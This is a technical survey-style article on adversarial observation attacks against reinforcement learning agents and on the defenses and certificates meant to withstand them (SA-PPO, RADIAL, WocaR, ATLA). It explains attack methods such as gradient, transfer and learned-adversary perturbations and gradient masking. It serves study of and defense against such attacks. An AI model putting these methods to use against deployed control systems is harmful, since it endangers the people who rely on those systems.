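# Transfer and black-box attacks as tests of robust reinforcement learning defenses

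## Observation attacks and what a robustness claim says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to a numerical reward. An observation attack is a small, deliberate change to the input a trained agent receives. The environment stays the same, but the agent acts on false information. A change too faint for a person to notice can make it fail. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained agents to withstand such changes, and for some agents they have computed proofs that no change below a given size can alter an action.

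A high published score under attack can mean that the agent is hard to fool, or only that the attack was weak. Transfer attacks and other black-box attacks, which do not use the agent's internal workings, sometimes reveal which. Whether they do depends on exactly what the evaluators claimed.

### Policies, returns and values

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state s, chooses an action a, and gets a reward and a new observation. Its policy π maps observations to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward of one episode, such as one game of Pong or one attempt by a simulated robot to walk. In training and in theory, researchers usually multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

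*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the value V(s) as the discounted return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Because Q gives the expected return for each possible action, an attacker can use it to find the most damaging one.

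Most agents in this literature are trained with one of two algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This suits games with only a few buttons. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy network directly. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, as Inkawhich, Chen and Li explain in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It also handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint.

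### The state-adversarial model

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to attack the observations of trained agents, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms, including DQN, and small perturbations lowered the return in every game and for every algorithm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the formal model of these attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

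An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and transition probabilities. The SA-MDP adds an attacker ν and a perturbation set B(s) for every state s. In state s, the attacker shows the agent ν(s), which can be any element of B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment transitions from the true state s.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from GPS readings. A wall runs along the right side of the road and ends at the 10-meter mark, and the car's policy is to turn right once it has passed the wall. The car is at 9.5 meters, and B(s) contains every reading within one meter of its true position. The attacker reports 10.2 meters. Turning right would be correct there, so the policy turns right, and the car hits the wall because it is still at 9.5 meters.

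For a fixed policy, the worst value that any attacker can force satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, while the transition probabilities p and the reward R depend on the true state s. The equation has the same form as that of an ordinary decision process with the attacker as the decision-maker, so finding the worst-case attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

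Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states and two actions, A1 and A2, to prove that an SA-MDP need not have any policy that is best from every state. Only A2 earns a point in state 1, and only A1 earns one in states 2 and 3. An agent that always picks the rewarded action earns one point per step forever, which at γ = 0.99 gives it a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose an attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent picks the wrong action every time and its value drops to 0. An agent that chooses by coin flip ignores what it sees, so its value is 50 with or without the attacker. An agent that always picks A1 has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1.

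Observation attacks can succeed even when the policy involves no neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) computes an agent's best policy exactly, without a network, in a small grid with a goal and several traps. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by a single cell repeatedly led it into a trap. A smoother network would not have helped, but a policy with memory recovered almost the full reward under the same attack.

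"Robust reinforcement learning" often means robustness to changes in the environment, such as a heavier robot or a more slippery floor, rather than to false observations. Schott and colleagues point out that a change in the dynamics alters the next state directly, whereas a false observation has an effect only if it changes the agent's action. One changed action may do no harm, but mistakes also affect which states the agent meets next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations therefore compound over an episode, unlike perturbations to an image classifier's inputs.

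### Norms and budgets

B(s) is nearly always the set of observations within a distance ε of the true one, where ε is the attacker's budget. The observations this budget allows depend on the distance measure.

The usual Atari agent receives the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels, for a total of 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two observations is the largest difference in any single value, so a limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 1/255 for Atari, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Their attack lowered an undefended DQN agent's score in Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Huang and colleagues often halved the return with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step, which is small enough to disappear when the image is rounded back to 8-bit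 values.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit restricts the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Shifting all 28,224 numbers by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 168/255, or about 0.66. Under the same limit, an attacker could instead change a single pixel by 168 of the 255 steps, from black to light gray. So an agent that withstands every ℓ2 change of 0.66 also withstands every ℓ∞ change of 1/255, but the reverse does not follow. Huang and colleagues also tried the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Under that limit, the best attack on one frame of Pong was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

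The other standard tests come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator with robots such as the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each observation is a list of sensor readings, 11 for Hopper and 111 for Ant. Researchers typically normalize each reading by dividing its deviation from the average by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation. In the 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets its budgets in raw sensor units, from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator and from 0.01 to 0.20 on other tasks. The same ε can therefore allow a much larger or smaller perturbation in one paper than in another.

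Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that real attackers do not respect such limits. They defend norm budgets by arguing that a system that fails within one will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too. The convention is still used in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), which applies the same ℓ∞ limit to networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond.

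### What the attacker can use

Every observation attack assumes that the attacker can alter the agent's input. Beyond that, assumptions differ a good deal. From most access to least, the main levels are these:

- The attacker holds the victim's weights and can compute its gradients, meaning the direction in which each input number pushes the output. This is white-box access.
- The attacker can submit observations to the victim and read its outputs. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such queries to train an imitation of the victim. They also used them to estimate its gradients by nudging one input number at a time, which takes two queries per number, or more than 56,000 for a single Atari observation.
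- The attacker can run the victim in its environment and watch the reward. That suffices for a learned adversary, an attacker that is itself a policy and learns by reinforcement to lower the victim's return.
- The attacker has the environment but not the victim, and trains a surrogate on the same task. Huang and colleagues separated attackers who know the victim's training algorithm and its settings from those who do not, and found that attacks weakened as knowledge shrank.
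- The attacker has only recordings or overheard signals from the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues denied the attacker the environment and let it overhear the agent's observations, with or without its actions and rewards. Fan and colleagues gave theirs 20 recorded episodes and a matching environment to practice in, but no queries.

All but the first of these are black-box settings, but they require very different access to the victim. A learned adversary doesn't need the victim's gradients but may need millions of steps of interaction with it, while a transfer attack from a surrogate may need no interaction with it.

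Researchers mostly test published defenses with white-box attacks, for two good reasons. Developers always have their own agent's weights, so white-box testing gives them an advantage over outsiders, as *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) argues. And Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the other way round. This implication holds for the best possible attacker at each level, since someone who has the weights can ignore them, but it need not hold for the particular attacks an evaluator runs. Under gradient masking, the victim's gradients do not lead to the harmful perturbations that exist, so a white-box gradient attack can do less damage than a perturbation computed on another network.

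### The four parts of a claim

According to Carlini and colleagues, a threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and without one a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For a reinforcement learning agent, the capabilities are the perturbation set and the knowledge is the attacker's level of access. The goal is reflected in the score that evaluators report, usually the average return. A robustness claim should also state which attacks the evaluators ran, because the worst case usually can't be computed exactly.

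That last item can completely change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO agent and an SA-PPO agent, trained with a penalty on how much its actions change within B(s). The figures below are average returns over 50 episodes on Hopper, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075.

| Attack | PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 3,704 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 3,709 |
| Gradient of the value network from training | 1,799 | 3,698 |
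| Largest change in action (MAD) | 1,505 | 3,443 |
| Gradient of a newly trained Q-function (Robust Sarsa) | 779 | 1,236 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 1,224 |

An evaluator who stopped after the third row would have reported that attacks do not affect SA-PPO. The attack in the last row reduces its return to a third of normal. It still does better than the undefended agent, but by a much smaller margin than an evaluator would expect from the earlier rows.

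Two training runs of the same algorithm can differ widely in robustness, so Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained 21 agents for each setting, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. Attackers may also target something other than return. Fan and colleagues measured safety violations, and warn that an attack that makes the robot crash early can lower the total number of violations while doing more harm. Scores should not be ranked together when the attackers had different goals or different access, a point the survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes about attack success rates in general.

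### Three ways a claim can fail

Let W be the lowest return that any attacker can force within B(s). The return under any particular attack is an upper bound on W, apart from sampling error. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof about every perturbation in the set, can establish a lower bound. Most published robustness scores come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on W, though readers can easily mistake them for lower bounds.

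Such a score no longer holds when someone finds a stronger attack inside the same set. On HalfCheetah, with ε = 0.15, five earlier attacks had left an SA-PPO agent with a return of at least 3,283. The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 3,028. The drop is modest, but it is not noise, since the standard deviation between episodes is about 20. The drop alone does not prove gradient masking, because an attack can also be weak if it optimizes the wrong objective or stops too soon.

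An attack outside the set of changes that a robustness claim covers does not refute the claim. If a defense is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5 and someone defeats it with an ℓ∞ change of 0.1, Carlini and colleagues consider that useful research but "not a break of the defense". The same applies to an Atari agent that withstands one brightness step on every pixel but fails when a single pixel turns from black to gray. Such failures do weaken any hope that the robustness would carry over to the attacks an agent might meet in use.

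A certificate should rule out every attack in the set it covers, so if one succeeds, the proof or the code must be wrong. Rounding errors can cause such failures. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a two-neuron network whose weights were so small that a published certifier rounded a key quantity to zero. The certifier declared the network's outputs safe against perturbations of any size, although the slightest change around an input of 0 could flip them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) exploited rounding errors in verifiers for image classifiers. Neither case involved a reinforcement learning agent, but certificates for agents are also computed in floating-point arithmetic.

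A sound theorem can also be applied where its assumptions do not hold. One well-known certificate for image classifiers adds random noise to the input and requires the noisy inputs to follow a known Gaussian distribution. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows why this certificate does not transfer directly to an agent. The agent's actions can reveal the noise it received, and if the attacker uses that information to choose the next perturbation, the noisy inputs no longer follow that distribution. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one earlier certificate for agents as valid only against attackers who do not adapt in this way. The proof supports a robustness claim only if the claim states this restriction, in which case an adaptive attack falls outside the claim.

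## How the robust training methods work and what they train against

The most direct way to make an agent robust is to attack it during training. In 2017, Kos and Song and, separately, Behzadan and Munir tried this on Atari agents. They used gradients to perturb game frames and put the perturbed frames in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN agent learns. Other groups trained simulated robots in a similar way. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked agents on half or all of their training steps, and the agents performed worse even when tested without an attack. On Hopper, the return without an attack fell from 3,168 for ordinary PPO to 174 when half the training steps were attacked and 6 when all of them were.

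Part of the problem was the attack used in training. PPO learns a state value V(s) but no action-value, so the attack searched for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). V(ŝ) estimates how well the agent would do if it were really in ŝ, but the harm from an attack depends on how bad the action chosen in response to ŝ is in the true state s. For example, a false reading that the robot is about to fall may have a very low value and still trigger an action that does no harm to a robot standing upright. According to the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the early attacks were too weak to teach an agent to withstand stronger ones.

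Training under attack is also less stable in reinforcement learning than in image classification. An image classifier is still trained on the correct label for every perturbed image, but an agent collects its own training data. When an attack makes the agent act badly, it reaches poor states and learns from them. This probably explains much of the collapse on Hopper.

For Atari, Zhang and colleagues add that the main weakness is probably the network, whose output can change sharply when the pixels barely change. They think controlling the network's smoothness directly works better than adding attacked frames to its training data.

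### SA-PPO and SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues justify the SA penalty on changes in action with a theorem. Let V(s) be the value of a policy π without an attacker and Ṽ(s), as before, its value under the worst one. Then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D_TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

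The proof uses the fact that an agent under a fixed attack ν behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy, π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)). Any bound on the difference in value between two policies therefore also bounds the loss in value from the attack. Zhang and colleagues take such a bound from earlier work on constrained policy optimization. It has one term for the different actions in states the agent would have visited anyway and another for the drift into different states.

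At γ = 0.99, the constant α is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the theorem's bound is informative only when the largest change in the action distribution is below about 0.005. The theorem gives a reason to penalize changes in action, but in practice it guarantees little about a trained agent.

To turn the theorem into a loss for PPO, Zhang and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is easier to compute, and D_TV is never more than √(KL/2). On robot tasks, PPO samples its action from a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the covariance C is the same in every state. The KL divergence then depends only on how far the mean moves, and the penalty is

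R_PPO = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

Suppose the action is a single torque with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the worst perturbation moves its mean from 0.2 to 0.5. The penalty for that state is ½ · (0.3/0.5)² = 0.18, so the total variation distance between the original and perturbed action distributions is at most 0.3.

SA-PPO minimizes PPO's usual loss plus a constant κ times this penalty. The budget ε starts at 0 and reaches its full size three quarters of the way through training. The same paper derives a similar penalty for DDPG, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution.

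The theorem takes the maximum over all states, but the penalty in the training loss sums over only the states that the agent visits during training, when nobody is attacking it. An attacker who pushes the agent off its usual path may reach states where training never applied the penalty. The penalty also leaves out rewards, which appear in the theorem, so a harmless change in torque is penalized as much as a disastrous one of the same size.

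For a DQN agent, the total variation distance is 0 if the preferred action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Gradient descent can't work with such a jump. SA-DQN uses a hinge loss instead:

R_DQN = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }.

Here a\* is the agent's preferred action at the true observation, and c is a small positive constant. The quantity in square brackets is the lead of another action over a\*. Training lowers this lead until a\* leads every other action by at least c at every observation in B(s), after which the penalty has no further effect.

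This is close to robust image classification, with a\* as the correct label. But a\* is just the action the network currently rates highest, and the penalty makes a poor choice as stable as a good one. That may be why SA-DQN trains without the penalty for 1.5 million of its 6 million steps.

### Searching for the worst perturbation or bounding it

Both penalties contain a maximum over B(s) that is too hard to compute exactly. Zhang and colleagues approximate it in two ways, by searching for a bad perturbation and by computing an upper limit on the effect any perturbation could have.

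For a search, the natural choice would be to start at the true observation s and climb the gradient of the penalty. This fails for SA-PPO because the penalty is a squared distance from μ(s). At ŝ = s the distance is zero, its smallest possible value, so the gradient there is zero too and the search never moves. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) solves this by adding random noise to each step:

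ŝ ← proj[ŝ + η ∇R(ŝ) + √(2η/β) ξ],

where η is the step size, β sets the amount of noise, ξ is a standard Gaussian random vector and proj moves the result back into B(s). SA-PPO takes ten such steps per state. SA-DQN does not have the zero-gradient problem and uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to B(s) after each one.

This kind of search can only underestimate the maximum, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap can be large. The penalty can therefore shrink either because the agent's actions have become stable throughout B(s) or because the unstable points have moved where the gradient steps miss them. The second case is gradient masking, and a gradient attack on the finished agent may miss the same perturbations that training missed.

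Convex relaxation instead errs by overestimating the maximum. The nonlinear activation functions between a neural network's linear layers make it hard to analyze, so the relaxation replaces each function's curve with a simple convex region that contains it. The relaxed network can produce every output of the real one, plus some that the real one can't, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. This bound takes little computation. As training lowers it, the true maximum cannot exceed it, regardless of where the gradients point. The same calculation also yields certificates for individual actions.

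The bound may be loose. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the version that requires the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons both copy it, and the output is the difference between the two neurons. The true output is always 0. IBP treats the neurons as if they could vary independently and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the penalty applies to a change that can't happen.

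Zhang and colleagues combined IBP with a slower method that gives tighter bounds. An Atari agent took about 15 hours to train with ordinary DQN, 40 hours with SA-DQN using gradient steps, and 50 hours with SA-DQN using convex relaxation.

### RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents RADIAL, a defense that also uses computed bounds but considers how much worse a changed action would be. Its loss is κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv, where L_nom is the underlying algorithm's loss and L_adv accounts for perturbations.

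For RADIAL-DQN, IBP supplies a lower bound Q̲(s, a, ε) and an upper bound Q̄(s, a, ε) on the value that the network could assign to each action when an attacker perturbs s by up to ε. If the lower bound of the chosen action a lies above the upper bounds of all other actions, no perturbation can change the choice. RADIAL penalizes the overlap between these ranges:

L_adv = average of Σ_y Q_diff(s, y) · Ovl(s, y, ε),

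where y runs over the actions and

- Q_diff(s, y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)), the estimated cost of taking y instead of a
- Ovl(s, y, ε) = max(0, Q̄(s, y, ε) − Q̲(s, a, ε) + ½ Q_diff(s, y)), the overlap plus a safety margin.

During the update, Q_diff counts as a constant. Otherwise the network could lower the loss simply by rating all actions alike.

Suppose an agent in Pong can move up, with Q = 3.0, or down, with Q = 2.0, and perturbations can shift either value by up to 0.6. The Q-value for up then ranges from 2.4 to 3.6, and the Q-value for down ranges from 1.4 to 2.6. Q_diff is 1.0, the overlap term is 2.6 − 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the loss is 1.0 · 0.7 = 0.7. Training narrows the ranges, and the loss reaches zero once neither value can shift by more than 0.25.

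Now suppose down is worth 2.9. The ranges overlap more, and the overlap term rises to 3.5 − 2.4 + 0.05 = 1.15. But Q_diff is only 0.1, so the loss falls to 0.115. An attacker who makes the agent switch between two almost equally good actions does little damage, and RADIAL's loss gives that switch only a small penalty.

SA-DQN instead requires a constant lead c, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1. In the second case, it would therefore push the two values a full point apart, although the actions differ by only 0.1. They argue that this distorts the Q-values, and they show an episode of Freeway in which SA-DQN consistently overestimates its future return.

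RADIAL is also sensitive to the factor in its margin, which Oikarinen and colleagues set to ½ for simplicity. When they later tried ¾, the agent's unattacked return in RoadRunner fell from about 44,500 to 4,870, and with ¼ it fell to about 20,400. In BankHeist, using ¼ made almost no difference to the unattacked return.

RADIAL-DQN starts from an ordinary trained agent and continues training it for 4.5 million steps. With IBP bounds alone, the whole process takes 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. SA-DQN can't simply switch to IBP alone. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this, the agent still learned Pong but scored zero in BankHeist even without an attack.

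The overlap loss needs a separate output for every action, so it doesn't work for continuous torques. RADIAL-PPO instead uses an upper bound on PPO's own loss under perturbation. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage A, meaning they turned out better than expected, and lowers the probability of actions with a negative advantage. RADIAL-PPO replaces each action's probability in this loss with the worst value that the bounds allow within B(s). If a good action has a probability of 0.5 at the true observation and a lower bound of 0.3, the loss uses 0.3. For a bad action, it uses the upper bound. Training therefore raises the guaranteed probability of good actions and lowers the highest possible probability of bad ones.

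### WocaR

RADIAL uses rewards to weigh a change of action, but Q and A are calculated as if nobody will attack the agent again. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home that both avoid a bomb, though one passes right next to it. The routes are equally good without an attacker, but under attack even a tiny change of direction on the route near the bomb can be fatal. A smooth network is therefore not enough, and the agent has to choose the other route. The paper's defense, WocaR, estimates the value of each action assuming that the attack continues.

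For this, WocaR needs the set of actions that an attacker could induce in a state. Liang and colleagues define A_adv(s) as all actions that the policy would take at some observation in B(s). The worst-case value of an action then satisfies

Q̲(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′)].

This looks like the usual Q-learning equation, except that the attacker picks the worst available next action. Here Q̲ means a worst-case return, whereas in RADIAL it was a bound on the network's output. Liang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the true worst-case value.

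The exact set of actions an attacker can induce is too hard to compute, so WocaR uses bounds on the network's output to find a larger set that contains it. Suppose the bounds are 1.0 to 2.0 for left, 1.6 to 2.4 for stay and 0.2 to 0.9 for right. The output for right is always lower than the output for stay, so the attacker can't induce right. The output for left could be higher than the output for stay, so left remains in the set. For a robot, the set is a range of torques, and WocaR searches for the worst one using 50 steps of gradient descent.

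WocaR trains a separate network, the worst-attack critic, to satisfy the equation. For each recorded step with reward r, it computes the target y = r + γ · min Q̲(s′, a′) and minimizes (y − Q̲(s, a))². The training uses experience the agent has already collected, so it requires no attacker and no extra steps in the environment.

In theory, the larger action set makes the estimate a lower bound on the true worst-case value. Liang and colleagues present this as an advantage over learned adversaries, which may miss the worst attack and so make a policy look safer than it is. But the critic is a network trained on limited data, and gradient descent may not find the worst torque, so the critic can still overestimate the worst-case value.

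The two versions of WocaR use the estimate differently in training. WocaR-PPO adds it to the advantage, replacing A with A + κ_wst · Q̲(s, a), so PPO favors actions that lead to good outcomes both with and without an attack. The weight κ_wst increases during training to 0.8 on most robot tasks and 0.5 on Ant.

WocaR-DQN keeps three networks. The first estimates the ordinary Q, and the second is the worst-attack critic. The third chooses the actions and learns from a weighted average of the other two, with equal weights by the end of training. Suppose the direct route home is worth 3.0 without an attack and 0.5 in the worst case, while the detour is worth 2.6 without an attack and 2.2 in the worst case. An ordinary DQN agent takes the direct route. With equal weights, the direct route scores 1.75 and the detour 2.4, so the WocaR agent takes the detour.

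WocaR also keeps the SA penalty on changes in action but multiplies it in each state by an importance weight,

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

The weight is large in states where the choice of action matters. In Pong, it is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the agent's next move hardly affects the outcome. PPO does not learn an ordinary Q-function, so WocaR-PPO uses V(s) minus the lowest worst-case value. Liang and colleagues found that adding the weight to SA-PPO also made that agent more robust.

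### ATLA and PA-ATLA

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues returned to training under attack with a much stronger attacker, a learned adversary. This neural network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ. If s + Δ lies outside B(s), the algorithm moves it inside. The agent is then shown the resulting state. Whenever the agent earns a reward r, the adversary earns −r.

ATLA alternates between two phases:

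1. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary attacks it and learns from the results.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the agent acts on the perturbed observations and learns to earn more reward in spite of them.

The loop then repeats, so the adversary keeps adapting to the agent's latest policy. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, each phase lasted one update.

The early methods treated each step separately, following the gradient of a critic. ATLA's adversary learns from the rewards of whole episodes, so it can make a change that does no immediate harm but leads to a fall later. Gradient masking doesn't stop this adversary because it never uses the agent's gradients.

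With a fixed adversary, the agent's task becomes a partially observable decision process, because a single observation no longer identifies the true state. Earlier observations and actions can help the agent infer that state, so Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory, and found that it was more robust than a network without memory. They also combined ATLA with a smoothness penalty like that of SA-PPO, since the two address different weaknesses.

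PA-ATLA keeps ATLA's alternating training of agent and adversary but replaces the adversary with PA-AD. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to learn which way to push the agent's action, then uses the agent's own network to find an observation that has this effect. This makes the search easier but requires white-box access to the agent.

Both methods require extra training resources because the adversary needs its own experience in the environment. Liang and colleagues estimate that this doubles the resources needed. The agent also learns to withstand the adversaries it meets in training, which may not be the worst ones. A two-legged Walker trained with PA-ATLA learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. By contrast, their WocaR agent learned to lower its body.

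### What each method trained and tested against

The original papers tested these defenses with different attacks, some of which closely resemble the training. The MAD attack uses SGLD to maximize the same change in action that SA-PPO minimizes, and one version of SA-PPO also uses SGLD in training. A good result under MAD shows that training achieved its immediate goal, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to attacks with a different objective. Testing SA-DQN with PGD, or ATLA with its own type of adversary, has a similar limitation. Robust Sarsa is a more independent test of SA-PPO because it uses a separately trained Q-function.

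In the table, SA-RL is the learned adversary from the ATLA paper, and MinBest is a single gradient step that makes the agent's best action less likely. All budgets are ℓ∞ limits on normalized sensor readings for robots and on pixel values for games.

| Method | Perturbation set in training | Adversary or bound in training | Attacks in the original paper | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 0.05 on Walker2d; 0.075 on Hopper and Humanoid | SGLD search or convex relaxation | Random noise, value gradient, MAD, Robust Sarsa, Robust Sarsa with MAD | Learned adversaries; transferred perturbations |
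| SA-DQN | 1/255 | PGD search or convex relaxation | PGD with 10 steps, and with 50 for the relaxation version | Learned adversaries; transferred perturbations; budgets above 1/255 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | Interval bounds on Q | PGD up to 5/255; Greedy Worst-Case Reward, an estimate of the worst return based on bounds | Learned adversaries; transferred perturbations; changes in brightness or contrast |
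| RADIAL-PPO | 0.075 on Walker2d and Hopper; 0.15 on HalfCheetah; 1/255 on games | Interval bounds on action probabilities | MAD up to 0.15 and a small test with a multi-step attack on robots; PGD up to 5/255 on games | Learned adversaries; transferred perturbations |
| WocaR-PPO | 0.05 on Walker2d; 0.075 on Hopper; 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant | Bounds on the actions an attacker can induce; worst-attack critic; SGLD search for the smoothness penalty | Random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | Transferred perturbations; patch attacks, which alter one region of an image |
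| WocaR-DQN | ℓ∞ limit on pixels | Interval bounds on Q; worst-attack critic | PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at 1/255 and 3/255 | Transferred perturbations; patch attacks |
| ATLA-PPO | 0.05 on Walker2d; 0.075 on Hopper; 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant | Learned adversary, in alternation with the agent | Earlier attacks such as Robust Sarsa; SA-RL | PA-AD, which came later; games with pixel inputs |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | ℓ∞ limit on sensor readings | PA-AD, in alternation with the agent | Learned adversaries, including PA-AD | DQN agents, because of the cost of alternating training |

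## What certificates prove and what they leave open

Only a proof can give a lower bound on W, the lowest return that any attacker can force. The output bounds that some of these methods use in training can provide a proof, but it usually covers a single action rather than the return.

### Certifying one action

Let a\* be the action that a DQN agent prefers at the true observation s. Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation to compute, for every other action a, a number u(s, a) such that

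Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ≤ u(s, a) for every ŝ in B(s).

If u(s, a) is below zero for every other action, a\* has the highest value everywhere in B(s), so no attacker can change the agent's choice in that state. Suppose the value of "up" exceeds that of "down" by 0.4 at the true observation, and the worst perturbation shrinks this gap to 0.1. The exact maximum of the value of "down" minus that of "up" is then −0.1. A tight relaxation might return −0.05, which certifies the action. A looser one might return 0.2, which fails to certify the action even though it is just as safe.

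The action certification rate is the share of an agent's actions in test episodes that this calculation certifies. Zhang and colleagues report it for both versions of SA-DQN, using 50 episodes per game and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Their attack is ten-step PGD.

| Game | Gradient-trained: return without and with attack | Rate | Trained with convex relaxation: return without and with attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
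| Pong | 21.0 → 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 23.7 | 0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 → 1,006 | 0 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 → 20,402 | 0 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 0.475 |

In Pong, both versions keep the perfect score of 21 under attack, but the relaxation certifies every action of the convex version and no action of the gradient-trained version. For the convex version, the attack result adds nothing to the proof. For the gradient-trained version, the score shows only that this PGD attack failed. The Pong figures are consistent both with a stable agent whose bounds are loose because training never tightened them and with gradient masking.

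An uncertified action is not necessarily vulnerable. On RoadRunner, more than half of the convex version's actions lack a certificate, yet PGD did not lower its return even with 50 steps.

A certified action is also not necessarily a good one. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a version of RADIAL-DQN that minimizes an upper bound on the ordinary DQN loss. On Freeway, it had a certification rate of 1.000 and a return of 21.75, both without an attack and under PGD at every strength up to 5/255. An ordinary DQN agent has a return of 33.9 on Freeway without an attack.

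Almost any perturbation changes a robot's torque slightly, so a certificate cannot prove that the action stays the same. Zhang and colleagues instead compute a bound on how much the action can change. Turning that into a guarantee about the return would also require a bound on how much each small change in torque affects the reward, which they consider hard to find in all but the simplest environments.

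### Why a high rate need not protect the return

If the relaxation certifies every action in an episode, the proof also covers the return. The attacker can't change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state as it would without an attack, and the same holds for every later step. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for Pong, but only for the starting conditions they tested, because games start at random and nobody can test every possible start. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly avoid the common term "certified defense" because such training provides no certificates on unseen data.

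The argument fails if even one step is uncertified. BankHeist's rate of 0.984 leaves 16 uncertified actions in every 1,000. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of those 16 steps, there are 2^16 = 65,536 sequences to check. The real number can be much larger, because a changed action leads to states that the original episode never visited, and these may have uncertified actions of their own. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that one changed action early on can send the agent down an entirely different path.

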